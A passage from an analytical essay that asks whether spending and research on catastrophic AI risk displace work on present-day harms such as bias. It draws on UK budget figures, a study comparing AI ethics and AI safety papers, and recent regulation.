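Kyle had left discrimination to DSIT, which Andy Burnham's government disbanded in 2026. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* lists new homes for the institute, research funding and the government's digital service, but none for the fairness programmes, which may well continue in another department. The institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which puts it closer to the prime minister than the fairness work ever was. Self (2026) reported in *Burnham* that by late November Burnham was telling MPs that AI could soon improve itself without human direction, and calling on countries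 to agree that people must always keep control.

### What the budgets show

Work on one kind of harm can grow even as its share of total spending falls. Suppose an institute has 100 staff, 20 of whom study social harms. The government, fearing a catastrophe, then expands it to 200 staff, 30 of whom study social harms. Their share has fallen from 20% to 15%, but there are ten more of them. If the government had instead kept the total at 100 and moved ten of the social harms staff to study the risk of biological weapons, social harms would have lost both share and staff. Only the second case is displacement in the sense that matters to someone harmed by a biased system.

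The British institute's budget has been growing. It was to receive £240 million under the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October 2026. The same announcement is one of the few places where spending on several kinds of harm appears together:

| Purpose | Amount |
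|---|---|
| **Biosecurity** | £165 million |
| **AI Security Institute** | £120 million |
| **Finding cyber vulnerabilities** | £70 million |
| **AI for cyber defence** | £60 million |
| **Understanding AI's effects on jobs and industry** | £10 million a year |

The four security items add up to £415 million. Five years of the work on jobs would cost £50 million, about an eighth as much. This suggests that security has a much higher priority for new money, but the comparison is rough because laboratories and disease surveillance cost more than economists do, and also help against natural outbreaks. Some of the institute's money presumably goes to societal resilience. The jobs money pays for research, while retraining and unemployment support come from other budgets.

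The announcement also doesn't show that security took money from jobs, since the government increased spending on both. Showing displacement would require budgets for each kind of harm over several years, and evidence of what the government would have spent otherwise. A breakdown of the institute's staff by area would be a good start. Without such figures, the evidence for or against displacement of money is weak, though a large imbalance between security and jobs is fairly clear.

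### Two research fields that rarely meet

Researchers compete for money, and many work in either AI ethics, which has mostly studied injustice and harms that are already happening, or AI safety, which has concentrated on risks from more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and researchers, including preprints. The nearly equal totals reflect how they built the collection and don't show that the fields produce equal amounts of work.

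They used a language model to score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Scores of 3 or 4 counted as high, which gave four groups:

| Engagement | Integration | Group | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Disengagement | 95.4% |
| **Low** | High | Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 |
| **High** | High | Critical bridging | 59 |
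| **High** | Low | Radical confrontation | 32 |

The two researchers checked 272 papers. Their agreement with the model was at first only moderate on engagement and lower on integration. It became substantial after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures aren't an independent check. A few dozen papers could easily belong in another group, but this would hardly affect the main result, which is that three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field.

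Open hostility is rare, but it is more common in ethics papers. About 1.5% of them reject the safety field's framing outright, over four times the share of safety papers that reject the ethics field's framing. Some of these ethics papers argue that a focus on future existential threats obscures harm that existing systems have already done. Some researchers therefore believe that displacement occurs, but their argument doesn't establish that it does.

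AI ethics and AI safety research overlap even in papers that ignore the other field. One of the researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy, using lists drawn from both fields. Among papers that ignored the other field, 17% of the categories assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists, and 28% of those assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists. Both fields study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, poor governance and, increasingly, malicious use. They also share methods for learning what people value and for explaining a model's decisions. But only ethics papers discussed facial recognition or the lack of recourse against automated decisions, and only safety papers discussed deliberate collusion between AI systems.

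Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't propose merging the fields. They want researchers to work together on particular problems, and they suggest five:

- What tests of AI systems can and cannot establish.
- How safeguards interfere with one another. For example, methods that reduce toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups.
- How to balance the security risks of open models against the concentration of power in a few companies.
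- Whether many individually safe systems are safe together, a subject that only six of the papers engaging with or combining the two fields addressed.
- How public oversight could restrain races between developers.

These choices are sensible because the same experiment or audit could serve both fields, reducing competition for money. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left funding out of their analysis, and they acknowledge that it may be a main cause of the hostility. Researchers in two fields can ignore each other's papers and still apply to the same foundation. The study's results therefore show that the fields are separate, but leave open whether either grew at the other's expense.

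### Regulation

Displacement seems most plausible in a legislature, where time is limited, but it is hard to demonstrate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the argument that existential risk distracts from current harms and finds several of its steps doubtful. One is the critics' claim that talk of existential risk drives hype and investment in AI, since the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. The paper takes more seriously the role of technology executives who resist regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves. This could well draw attention away from current harms, and the voluntary White House accord suggests that it can weaken rules on catastrophes too.

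Official guidance has dropped or downgraded some harms, but this is weak evidence that attention to other harms displaced them. Europe's drafters made discrimination optional, but the four risks that remained compulsory were already on the list, so no new risk replaced it. The White House made a political choice when it told NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its guidance. Better evidence of displacement would be a committee that shelved a bill on biased hiring software because it had used up its time on a bill on biological weapons.

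The reverse worry, that attention to everyday harms displaces catastrophic risk, has even less support in law. California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on catastrophic risk although the public seems more concerned about everyday harms. But these laws were narrow in scope, so they don't show what would have happened to the catastrophic-risk provisions in a bill that also covered discrimination.

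Some rules would address several kinds of harm at once, so legislators would not have to choose between them. Public oversight appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class as critical bridging, and in 7 of the 26 ethics papers that attack the safety field's framing. An auditor with legal access to a company's models could test them both for biased decisions and for help with weapons, and legislators would need to create that right of access only once.
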